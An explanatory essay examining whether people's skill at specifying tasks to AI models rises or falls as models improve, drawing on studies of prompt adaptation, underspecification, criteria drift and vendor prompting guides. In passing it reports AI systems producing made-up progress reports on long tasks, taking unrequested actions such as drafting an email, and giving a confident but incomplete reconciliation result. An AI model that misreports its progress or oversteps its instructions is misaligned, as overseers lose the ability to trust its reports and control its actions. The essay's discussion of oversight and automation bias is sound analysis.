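# Will people get better or worse at specifying tasks to AI as models improve?

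## What specifying a task involves

Specifying a task means stating what it should achieve, what limits apply, and how to tell when it is done. People do this when they brief a builder or hand work to a colleague. Since the early 2020s, they have also specified tasks for large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and respond to instructions in ordinary language. Many of these models now work as coding agents, which read, write and run code over many steps from a single instruction, often with nobody watching until they finish.

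Conventional software does exactly what its instructions specify. A language model also fills in much of what they leave out, and stronger models tend to fill in more. This may make people better at specifying tasks, since they can delegate larger and harder ones, or worse, since they can say less and still get a useful result. Specifying a task involves several abilities, and practice with AI may improve one while another weakens.

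### The five parts of the skill

1. Finding out what one wants.
2. Stating it, so that someone else could act on it.
3. Setting limits: what the other party must not do, or must not decide alone.
4. Fixing acceptance criteria, the conditions that the result must meet before one accepts it.
5. Checking, which means judging whether the result meets the requirements, including those that nobody wrote down.

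Suppose an accountant at a small company wants a script for the month-end bank reconciliation, which involves comparing the bank's statement with the company's general ledger (its master record of accounts) and explaining every difference. The accountant types, "Write a script that reconciles our bank account each month and flags anything odd." Real requests are often this loose. A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to match a month's transactions and "flag anything that doesn't line up".

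An agent can write a script from that, and the script will probably run. Whether it is the right script depends on what the accountant wants, and the obvious goal, two totals that agree, is too weak. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on bookkeeping tasks written by accounting experts. One task concerned a law firm's account for costs that it pays on clients' behalf and expects to recover. Muse-Spark-1.1 found a balance of $0.00 in both records and reported that the ledger needed no adjustment, an answer that anyone who wanted only matching totals would have accepted. But $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees belonged in that account, and the firm had recorded them as ordinary expenses. The model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them.

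So the accountant settles on a different aim, a list of every item that somebody must correct before the books close, and writes a second request:

> Compare the January bank export with the general ledger in Xero, and ignore the old QuickBooks file. Put every bank line in exactly one of four lists: matched, timing difference, needs a correcting entry, or unexplained. Draft the correcting entries but do not post them, and change nothing dated before January. Show me any unexplained item above $500. We pay our landlord $4,200 twice on the first of each month, as rent for two identical units, so accept both payments but flag a third. First try the script on December, which I did by hand. Your lists should agree with mine.

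The opening sentences state the task, and the ban on posting entries sets a limit. The rule about the landlord covers an edge case, an unusual situation in which a sensible general rule ("two equal payments on one day are a duplicate") would give the wrong result. The December comparison is a strong acceptance criterion because the accountant worked out the right answer before seeing the script's.

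Someone still has to check the result. If a fraudulent invoice reached the ledger in January and the company paid it, the bank line matches the ledger line, the script puts it in the "matched" list, and every written criterion holds. Only a person who reads the supplier names and notices one they don't recognize will catch it. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* recommends reviewing the specification before any coding starts, with a second agent looking for ways to meet every written criterion and still defeat the purpose. That helps with loopholes someone can foresee, but spotting the strange supplier requires knowing the company.

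### Which gaps a model can fill

The accountant's first request is underspecified. It leaves out things that matter to the accountant, so the model must guess them. A useful test from Yang, Shi and colleagues' *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) is whether several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Underspecification is ordinary in human speech and does not imply carelessness. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window passed on all of it only 34% of the time.

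The model's part in specifying a task is intent inference, which means filling gaps in the request with its best guess of what the person wants. Developers train models to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models' behaviour, says Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably does not want its content rewritten. It also says Claude should consider the goal behind a request and the standards the person would not think to mention.

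For the reconciliation script, the gaps differ a great deal in where their answers lie.

| What the vague request leaves out | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| How to lay out a bank reconciliation; what to do with uncleared cheques | General accounting knowledge, which the model has |
| Column names and date formats | The files, which the agent can read |
| Whether two equal payments to the landlord are a mistake | The leases, if the agent has them and opens them; otherwise the accountant |
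| Which of two ledgers holds the real books | Usually the accountant, though an agent can notice the problem and ask |
| How large a difference needs a person's attention | A decision that the company has to make |
| Whether the script may post entries | A decision about authority, again the company's |

Anthropic's *Reconciliation*, a set of instructions for its models, similarly spells out the standard method in full, including adding deposits that the bank has not yet credited and subtracting cheques that it has not yet paid. For review thresholds, it gives examples (a supervisor reviews items above $10,000, a controller those above $50,000) and tells each organisation to set its own. skills.sh's *close-month*, a similar set of instructions for the whole month-end routine, requires an agent that finds two connected ledgers to ask which one holds the books.

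Better models and wider access to files will keep shrinking the part of the table that depends on knowledge or records. For example, information about the leases that only the accountant seems to know may be sitting in a folder. But a model can't infer a decision that nobody has made yet. It can propose a $500 threshold for the accountant to adopt, but the accountant then has to notice that there was a choice.

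*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much coding agents' success depends on information that the client has. It gave agents incomplete requests for 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Another model played the client and knew the full requirements. GPT-5.6 Luna passed every test on 6% of the tasks when it had only the request and the supplied files, 49% when it could also question the client before starting, and 75% when it had the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that asked questions, passed 67%.

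Asking the client questions recovers a lot, but the simulated client, unlike most real ones, already knew every answer. An accountant who has never thought about the two rent payments cannot explain them when the agent asks. The experiment shows the harm done when clients don't state their requirements, but it provides little evidence about clients who have not yet worked out what they want.

Models also fill in some kinds of missing detail better than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents worked out before writing code with a validated list of what they needed to know. The agents captured the intent and scope of a task most reliably. They did worse on the structure of the code and on what the data meant, where the agent Codex covered about 42% of the points.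 Yang and colleagues had found something similar in models from 2024 and early 2025. Those models reliably met 41% of the requirements that a prompt left out, including 71% of requirements about format but only 23% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. Those models are old, and the percentages have surely changed. But the accountant's rent rule is a conditional requirement about what the data mean, so it falls in the areas where both studies found models weakest.

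### What would count as getting better or worse

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without. One can improve while the other declines. If the company switches to a stronger model, its reconciliations may improve while the accountant becomes less able to produce or judge one alone. A study that grades only the finished reconciliations will show the improvement and miss the decline.

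A fair test of people's unaided skill at instructing an AI has them write their requirements and acceptance criteria without a model's help, and grades that document before any model fills the gaps. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, where they graded novices' requirements separately from the output that a model produced from them.

Unaided performance can fall for more than one reason. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, an accountant who reconciled accounts by hand for ten years, then handed the work to an AI agent, can no longer spot a misplaced fee. Non-acquisition is the failure to learn the skill in the first place, as may happen to a trainee who only ever uses the agent. Testing the trainee every year would show no decline, because the trainee never had the skill, so it is more informative to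 compare the trainee with people who learned the work by hand.

People may also get worse at one part of specifying while getting better at another. The accountant might forget how to write matching rules but become much quicker at finding the flaw in rules the agent proposes. A single overall score would hide these changes, which is a good reason to measure the five parts separately.

Unaided skill still matters when the AI is always at hand, mainly because people need it to check the AI's work. An overseer, the person responsible for directing an AI system and catching its errors, needs some grounds for judgement that do not come from the system. Without them, the overseer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough independent checking. An empty "unexplained" list in a reconciliation, for example, makes it very easy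 to stop looking. Anthropic tells users to have qualified professionals review every reconciliation before sign-off, but that safeguard depends on the professionals' ability to see what is wrong, and they get less practice as the agent does more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation.

The same concern arises on a larger scale in AI safety research, where "scalable oversight" methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot easily judge unaided. For instance, one model might criticise another's answer while a person decides between them. Such methods can make up for missing expertise, but they still need a person who knows what the work was for.

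### The rival predictions

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that models will get better at guessing what people want, but they disagree about what people will still need to do.

Some enthusiasts think generative AI leaves people almost nothing to specify. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) quotes one who holds that "you just have to say something to the computer". O'Reilly reports a working programmer's version of this view, that detailed specifications are obsolete and people can give the model a rough goal and fix what comes back. If they are right, then as models improve, results from a given model should depend less on how well the person wrote the instruction. In a test like that of Li and colleagues, the score without questions should rise towards the score with complete requirements.

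Ma and colleagues expect clear specification to stay valuable. Software can automate prompting tricks, such as telling a model to "think step by step", but people have to supply their own requirements because these are hard to predict. When they moved from GPT-4o to the stronger o3-mini, the output followed the stated requirements more closely, so stating them was still useful. O'Reilly goes further and argues that as code becomes easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what "correct" means and in verifying it. The reasoning is that spreadsheet users have to turn what they want into formulas, whereas agent users only have to say what they want, so how well they say it becomes the bottleneck for as long as they have to tell the tool anything.

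But a skill can become more valuable without becoming more common. If careful specifiers keep or widen their lead over careless ones as models improve, that would support the prediction that the skill will become more valuable. To show that people are also getting better at it, researchers would need to find that the specifications people write unaided become more complete as they gain experience with agents.

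The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes a more combative case for precision in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), published on Haskell for all. Gonzalez argues that a document exact enough to produce working software reliably must resemble code, so writing it is no easier than programming. The published specification for Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating coding agents, contains database fields, formulas and pseudocode. Gonzalez gave it to the agent Claude Code and asked for a version in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even once it ran without errors it made no progress on a trivial job. This was a single attempt in March 2026, with a specification that Gonzalez considered badly written, so it proves little about what models can do. If the argument is right, the amount of detail needed for a reliable result on a given task should stay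 roughly constant from one generation of models to the next, which is easy to test. Gonzalez also claims that even an agent able to read minds could do little for a person whose own thoughts are confused, a limit that better models are less likely to remove.

In *An Ode to the Exacting Pedantry of Computers*, Nielsen describes how programming clarifies confused thoughts. Programming languages require programmers to settle details, which raises questions they hadn't considered, some of which reveal that the idea was a poor one. For Nielsen, people form their intent by articulating it. When a model fills in the details, the people building the software may never face those questions, and may learn what the model assumed only when their users run into the effects. For example, an accountant who writes the duplicate-payment rule by hand has to think about how it treats the landlord's monthly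 rent, but one who accepts the agent's default may not think about it until the script drafts an entry to reverse a month's rent.

A decent reply to Nielsen is that a draft can provoke thought as well as a compiler can. People often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want, and Sarkar describes a style of exploratory programming in which the goal emerges from trying things. When drafts take little effort to produce, people can try more of them. One could test this reply by asking people who have just finished similar projects, some with an agent and some by hand, how their product should behave in situations the instructions never mentioned. They would have to answer without the AI. It would favour Nielsen if the agent users had left more of these questions undecided. If they had settled as many as the people who worked by hand, then the drafts had helped them work out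 what they wanted, as articulating it used to.

Sarkar worries that generative AI supplies people's intentions as well as carrying them out, and that it supplies similar ones to everybody, an effect Sarkar calls "mechanised convergence". On this view, forming an intention is already hard and depends partly on resistance, as when a carpenter adjusts a plan to the grain of the wood. A tool that offers no resistance removes that help. The influence may be too slight to notice in any one exchange, so asking users whether they got what they wanted would not detect it. A test would instead have to give many people the same open-ended task, some with a model and some without, and check whether those with a model ask for more similar things. If their requests are as varied as the other group's, the model is carrying out their intentions without reshaping them, at least on that task.

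## Experiments on how people instruct better models

People who choose the newest model differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing their prompts reveals little about the model's effect. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, avoided this problem by assigning models at random. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 people a picture and asked them to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. One group used OpenAI's DALL-E 2, another used its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, and a third used DALL-E 3 with a language model, GPT-4, rewriting each prompt first. Participants didn't know which version they had or that GPT-4 rewrote some prompts.

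Each person had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, so every prompt had to contain the full description. Many people took a while to grasp this, and scores dipped on the second attempt, when many prompts referred back to the first. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The more alike two images' lists are, the closer their score is to 1.

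One target image, which participants could see while writing their prompts, showed a masked woman with a basket of groceries. A prompt that listed her blond hair, surgical mask, black gloves, white T-shirt and red basket produced a close match. A less successful prompt described a stock photo of a woman with groceries "during the pandemic" and mentioned the gloves but none of the other details.

On average, people using DALL-E 3 produced images that were 0.0164 more similar to the target than those of people using DALL-E 2, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were 24% longer, and the gap widened over the ten attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably added description rather than padding. People using DALL-E 3 were also more likely to keep their previous prompt and refine it.

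### Running old prompts on the new model

The researchers then ran both groups' prompts on both generators. The scores below are relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | No significant difference | +0.0164 |

Switching to DALL-E 3 improved the results from the old prompts by 0.0084, which Jahani and colleagues call the model effect. The prompts people wrote for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079, the prompting effect, so a little under half of the gain came from changes in how people wrote prompts. Those same prompts did not detectably improve DALL-E 2's results, which suggests that extra detail helps only when the model can use it.

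The even split is imprecise. The prompting effect is the less certain of the two (p = 0.024), and its share of the gain ranges from 45% to 56% depending on how the researchers score similarity. OpenAI's system also offered no way to turn off GPT-4's rewriting, so for the plain DALL-E 3 group the researchers added a hidden instruction before each prompt telling GPT-4 not to change it. GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts, though less heavily than in the rewriting group. If it altered short prompts more than detailed ones, the true split could be different.

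The word "adaptation" may also suggest more than the experiment tested, because no participant switched models. Each person used one generator for less than half an hour and learned by trial and error what worked on it. Someone who had used DALL-E 2 for months might have kept the same prompting habits with DALL-E 3.

In the group whose prompts GPT-4 freely rewrote, the advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank to 0.0069. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that the person hadn't asked for, or subtly changed the meaning. It had very little information from which to infer the person's intent, since it received the prompt but not the target picture. A current model would surely rewrite more sensibly, and if it could see the target it might do better than most people. Without the target, it would still have to guess details missing from the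 prompt, such as the colour of the basket.

The worst performers gained most from the better generator, but the benefit of adapting prompts did not differ significantly between strong and weak performers. Experience with AI didn't seem to help. People who rarely used generative AI tended to do better than those who used it often, and frequent programmers did worse than others. These are only correlations, but they are evidence against the idea that using AI tools is enough to teach people to describe what they want. One reason may be that the feedback is noisy. When a prompt produced a better image by chance than it usually would, people tended to build on it as though they had found a good prompt.

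This experiment mainly tests stating what one wants, which is one of the five parts of specifying a task. People had a target picture, so they already knew what they wanted and could check each attempt by comparing the two images. These conditions are close to ideal for learning to write better prompts. By contrast, an accountant who wants a reconciliation script has no finished reconciliation to compare with the result.

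### Why effort can fall as models improve

To explain their results, Jahani and colleagues offer a small piece of mathematics. The quality of the result, Q, depends on the model's capacity to turn prompts into what the person wants (θ), the person's skill at prompting (s), and the effort the person puts in (x):

Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

Quality can approach 1 but never reach it, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Effort also has a cost, k per unit, so the person chooses the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. That happens when one more unit of effort adds exactly k to quality, which gives

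x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

and a quality of 1 − k/(θs). (If θs is smaller than k, no effort is worthwhile.)

The authors write that x* rises as θ rises, so better models encourage people to put more into their prompts. But this holds only up to a point, as one can see by taking a step that the paper leaves out and differentiating x* with respect to θ:

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

This is positive only while θs is below e·k, or about 2.72k. A better model makes each unit of effort achieve more, which is a reason to put in more, but it also leaves less to fix. Once θs passes e·k, the second effect is larger, so it makes sense to put in less effort as the model improves.

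Take a person with skill s = 0.5 and an effort cost of k = 0.1:

| Model capacity θ | Best effort x* | Quality | Quality gained per unit of extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.47 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

Effort peaks near θ = 0.54 and then declines. If this person moved from the weakest model to the strongest and kept working just as hard on prompts, quality would reach 0.82. The best choice is to put in less effort and accept 0.80. Skill is also worth much less with the strongest model, so there is less reason to acquire it.

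The paper's appendix contains the same turning point, although the paper doesn't discuss it. The formula for the prompting effect includes the factor 1 − ln(θs/k), which becomes negative when θs exceeds e·k. This undercuts one of the paper's predictions, that skilled people gain more than others from adapting their prompts. The proof requires ln(θs/k) to exceed 2, where the prompting effect is already negative, so the prediction actually describes skilled people losing less quality than others as they put less effort into prompting.

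The equations also suggest that the participants were still on the rising side of the peak. For a small upgrade, the prompting effect's share of the total gain is 1 − ln(θs/k). A share of about half implies that θs was about 1.65k, and that effort would start to fall once θ had grown by roughly another 65%. This is only a rough guide, because nobody can measure θ directly. But image generators have improved enormously since 2023, and people copying the same 15 pictures today might well write shorter prompts than the DALL-E 3 group did.

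All this assumes that the task stays the same. A harder task effectively lowers θ, because the model is less able to turn a prompt into what the person wants. So someone who uses each new model for more ambitious work could stay indefinitely in the range where effort rises as models improve, while someone who repeats the same monthly job passes the peak and puts in less. Higher stakes work like a lower k. They call for more effort with any given model, but effort also starts to decline at a weaker model.

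The equations hold skill (s) constant. If people keep their skill only by using it, putting in less effort would lower s over time, and the table would understate what they lose.

### Evidence from text and code

No full replay of this kind seems to exist yet for language models or coding agents. The closest large experiment with text had less encouraging results. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks and randomly assigned them one of 13 language models or none. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it.

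Newer models cut the time people took per task by about 8% for each year of progress, but didn't improve the quality of their work. When the models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best exceeded 6. People using the best models still averaged about 4.35, the same as people using much weaker ones. People's work with a weak model was better than what that model produced alone, but their work with the strongest model was worse than what it produced alone.

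Merali concludes that people bring excellent drafts down towards their own level. That may be right, but the participants had no financial reason to aim for a 6, because any grade of 5 or more earned a $15 bonus. They may also have given the model less information about the task than it had when it worked alone. The experiment did not rerun their prompts, so it can't separate the effects of poor instructions from those of poor editing.

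Even so, people seem to have cancelled the gain in quality altogether, whereas in the image experiment their adjustments accounted for nearly half of the gain from a better model. Feedback may explain some of the difference, because people can see that a generated basket is the wrong colour but can't tell from a mediocre report how much better it could have been.

*Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined prompts that 80 beginning programmers had written in early 2023 for an OpenAI code model, and also ran them on two versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's model from 2024. Many of the prompts still failed, far more because the students had left out information than because of how they phrased the rest. The Llama models are weak by today's standards, and a current model would fill in more of the missing information. The study had no prompts from similar students who had learned on the newer models, so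 it doesn't show whether they would leave out less or more.

How much a prompt matters also depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variation in originality to the prompt, nearly as much as the 41% it attributes to the choice of model. The prompt accounts for only 4% of the variation in the quantity of output, so an experiment that just counted ideas would miss the prompt's effect on originality.

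Chat logs are weaker evidence because users weren't assigned to models, but they include people who switched models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. People settled into a small set of phrasings within three to five sessions and then mostly stuck to them. But when 246 people who were used to GPT-3.5 tried GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a newcomer's. So a new model can disrupt people's habits, at least briefly. The study compared only the wording around the content of each request, so it doesn't show whether the requests became more complete.

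Over a longer period, people seem to say less in their prompts. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the action ("translate", "summarize") fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A prompt in the middle of a conversation can be clear without naming the action ("to English"), but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. We would expect this decline past the effort peak, but it could also have occurred because ChatGPT attracted more casual users. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

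It is more useful to look at what people omit from a prompt than at how much they write. Someone who pastes in a Spanish letter and types "to English" has not become worse at specifying tasks, because the model can work out that they want a translation. Omitting a requirement that the model cannot work out can do harm.

### What people leave out, and what models guess

*Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined what more than 900 students in a first programming course left out of their instructions to an AI model. Each student saw a diagram of what a program should do, such as finding the position of the last zero in a list, and had to get GPT-4o mini to write the program. The model never saw the diagram, so the student's instructions were its only information about the task. Most students found this easier and more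 enjoyable than writing code themselves.

The students' most common mistake was leaving out key details, such as the type of value the program should return. Pădurean and colleagues think this was partly because students did not realize the details mattered and partly because they relied on the AI to infer them. When the code failed, students mostly tried to clarify their request or looked at the problem again. Fewer traced through the code or examined the tests it had failed. They therefore got much more practice at stating requirements than at working out why a result was wrong.

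The harm from leaving out a requirement depends on how well the model guesses it. Yang and colleagues tested this with 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of its task's requirements. Models guessed 41% of the unstated ones, where a requirement counted as guessed only if at least 98% of outputs met it. The strongest model tested, o3-mini, guessed 44.7%, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. Leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.

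How a model handles unstated requirements can also change without warning. When a developer updated a model, unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to show a large drop in how often the model met them. For example, when prompts didn't ask for text that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce it. People who have learned what they can leave out of a prompt may have to learn it again after an update, and may not know that anything has changed.

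Writing every requirement into the prompt made the models of 2024 less reliable at meeting them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o met 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. Developers also spent much of their effort on requirements they didn't need to state, since models guessed 65% of the requirements in real developers' prompts anyway. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the requirements most worth stating, which shortened the prompts by more than 40% and slightly improved the results.

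A shorter prompt is not always a worse specification. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a full list of requirements and testing the output against all of them, including any left out of the prompt. Someone who does this can shorten the prompt with each new model without losing any requirements. Someone else might send the same prompt with no such list, and without knowing what it leaves unspecified. The experiments on prompt length cannot distinguish these two people, but a test of how well they specify tasks unaided could.

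### Criteria that change once people see results

People will probably revise even a careful list of requirements once they see the results. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who used language models in their jobs set up automatic checks on a model's output. The model had to pick out the names of things mentioned in tweets. Participants chose criteria for a good answer, graded some answers as good or bad, and then saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their grades.

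Participants kept changing their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call "criteria drift". People work out the criteria they need for grading by doing the grading. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Sometimes participants saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of and wanted to add a criterion, and sometimes they reinterpreted one they already had. For instance, two participants at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both decided that it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns.

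Some criteria were ambiguous in ways that the people who wrote them hadn't noticed. Every participant wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but one meant that the model should leave Nike out altogether if a tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted Nike listed without the "#". The tool gave both of them the same check, which looked for the "#" symbol and so suited only the second participant.

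This limits any specification that people write in advance. To write a criterion, a person has to imagine how one result could be better than another, and real results vary in ways that nobody imagined. Suppose the accountant runs the reconciliation script and finds, among the "timing differences", a cheque that a supplier hasn't cashed for ten months. The script has followed its instructions, since the company has recorded the cheque and the bank hasn't yet paid it. But the accountant will want to know why the supplier hasn't cashed it, and will realize that the request should have included an age limit. A more carefully written request might have covered this case, but it would have missed others.

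The study was small, and the researchers supplied the task. People working on something they know well may start with firmer criteria, as the accountant probably would. Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adjusting their criteria to the particular answers they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read students' work. If they are right, a new model can lead people to revise criteria that seemed final, because it produces different results and makes different mistakes.

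Better models could make it easier or harder for people to refine their criteria. They produce drafts quickly, which gives people more chances to discover what they want. But some of the participants' new criteria came from seeing obviously bad answers, and better models produce fewer of those. If the remaining mistakes are subtle, people may have nothing to prompt further refinement and assume their criteria are complete. No experiment has compared how much people's criteria change with weaker and stronger models.

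It is also hard to tell whether people are learning or lowering their standards. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realized their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model could do. A criterion fixed beforehand, like the accountant's December comparison, offers some protection against lowering standards, because the accountant can't loosen it to suit the script without noticing.

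## Which instructions current models still need

AI companies publish advice on how to instruct each new model, and people write instructions for coding agents. Both sources cover much newer models than the experiments do, and they indicate which parts of a specification models no longer need. They can't show whether people could still write those parts. A company may delete a rule because its model now does the right thing without it, even though the people who wrote the rule could still write one. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell the models and want them to seem easy to use.

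### What Anthropic deleted from Claude Code

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. Anthropic made the cut for its more advanced models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

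Under one of the old rules, Claude was to "default to writing no comments", the notes in code meant for human readers, and keep any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew this was sometimes wrong, since some users want more comments and very complex code may need a long explanation. It kept the rule because older models' comments were often incorrect. The new rule is to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom".

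The new rule directs the model to existing code for the right amount of commenting, which the old rule specified outright. An agent can usually work out the right amount from the files, just as it can find the column names in the accountant's bank export. In a new project there is no code to match, so a user with firm views on comments still has to state them.

Having fewer rules also reduces contradictions. In its own staff's sessions, Anthropic found conflicts between the system prompt, the user's request and other instructions, so that a single request to Claude contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder.

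The 80% figure needs some caution because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations or give scores. Coding evaluations typically test whether code works, so they could easily miss a change in how well the comments suit the user. Anthropic also moved some instructions instead of deleting them. Its guidance on code review and verification is now in skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them, and its instructions for using tools are now in the tools' descriptions.

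*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) measured what coding agents send to their models. The researchers ran 1,886 releases of five agents, each in an empty folder with the same short prompt, and intercepted the first request to the main model. Between the earliest and latest releases, requests grew in four of the five agents, by a factor of 2.3 in Claude Code and 7.8 in OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code's latest release, from August 2026, the system prompt made up only 13% of the request. The description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, was longer than all the instructions outside the tool definitions.

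An 80% cut is also hard to find in these captures. The latest system prompt has 9,517 characters. In an earlier release, the whole request had only 20,380, because Anthropic had replaced 18 tool definitions with a search tool for a day. Even if that request had consisted entirely of the system prompt, the latest prompt would be only about 53% shorter. The prompt may have grown after that release and then shrunk, or Anthropic may have measured a version for a different model.

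The captures are more useful for showing what kinds of instruction remain. Paixão and colleagues sorted the text outside the tool definitions by purpose.

| Purpose of the text in Claude Code's request | Median share over all releases | Share in the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| When and how to use tools | 26.7% | 3.5% |
| How to analyse, change and verify code | 12.0% | 1.1% |
| What the user reads, and in what form | 25.8% | 13.8% |
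| Which tasks to do, and how independently | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| Permissions and actions that are hard to reverse | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Lists of available skills, agents or tools | None | 37.4% |

The new lists take up over a third of the text, which alone would shrink every other share by over a third. That explains most of the fall in the third row, but the first two rows fell much further. Part of their fall must come from instructions moving elsewhere, since the tool definitions nearly tripled in length and the study didn't capture skills that load later. Even so, the remaining text has shifted from how to do the work towards which work to do and how independently to do it.

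Instructions that limit what an agent may do have been more durable. The text about permissions and risky actions did not get shorter in any of the five agents between the earliest and latest releases, and in Qwen Code, Alibaba's agent, it grew by 3,400 characters. Developers of the four open-source agents changed this text more often to correct something the model did or steer it towards behaviour they wanted than for safety, which they seldom gave as a reason.

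The comment rule has been less stable. Anthropic changed it five times over these releases and may change it again. For a long stretch, the rule banned comments unless the user asked for them.

### What the newest guides ask people to write

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. One short instruction can now often replace a long list. For instance, instead of listing every situation in which the model should stop and ask, developers can tell it to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change in the scope of the task, or information that only the user has.

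Anthropic still recommends telling Fable 5 why the user wants something, who it is for and what they will do with it, because the model tends to do better when told the purpose than when it has to infer it. Anthropic also recommends stating limits, since Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody asked for, such as drafting an email. For long tasks, it recommends telling the model to report only progress that it can support with evidence from the session. In Anthropic's tests, an instruction like this nearly eliminated made-up progress reports.

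Anthropic also suggests having the model set up regular checks in which separate agents compare its work with the specification. These agents tend to do better than a model criticising its own work, but they could still miss the accountant's fraudulent invoice, which met every written criterion.

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* compares this to working with a capable colleague. The user explains the situation and agrees on what a strong result looks like, then spends less time checking each step and more deciding what the work should be. This is how Anthropic hopes people will use the time they save, but they could equally well use it for something else.

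Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but the advice for its successor covers similar topics. *Prompting best practices* covers models up to Fable 5.2, and its Chinese edition, *提示最佳实践*, lists the subjects of a separate guide to Fable 5.2. They include when to seek approval, how to report to the user, how to get long tasks finished, and what to do with prompts designed for earlier models.

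OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 but not the newer GPT-6.2, is also more about initiative than method. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, whereas earlier models were more likely to make an assumption. Asking should help users who know the answer, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment, where a simulated client answered agents' questions.

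Some developers will find the questions a nuisance, so OpenAI supplies sample instructions that tell the model to infer what the user wants and keep going unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible. A developer who adopts them decides for every user that the model should guess more often. If the accountant's software works this way, the agent may never ask about the two rent payments, and the accountant won't know it could have asked.

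Google's advice is closer to what all three companies used to recommend. Its *Prompt design strategies* begins by recommending clear and specific instructions, and Google Cloud's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends adding more explicit, step-by-step instructions if the first attempt fails. Anthropic, by contrast, now recommends that Fable 5 users consider removing old instructions to see whether the model does better without them. But Google's pages give general advice for its Gemini models, so the difference may reflect how often each company revises its pages more than what its newest models need.

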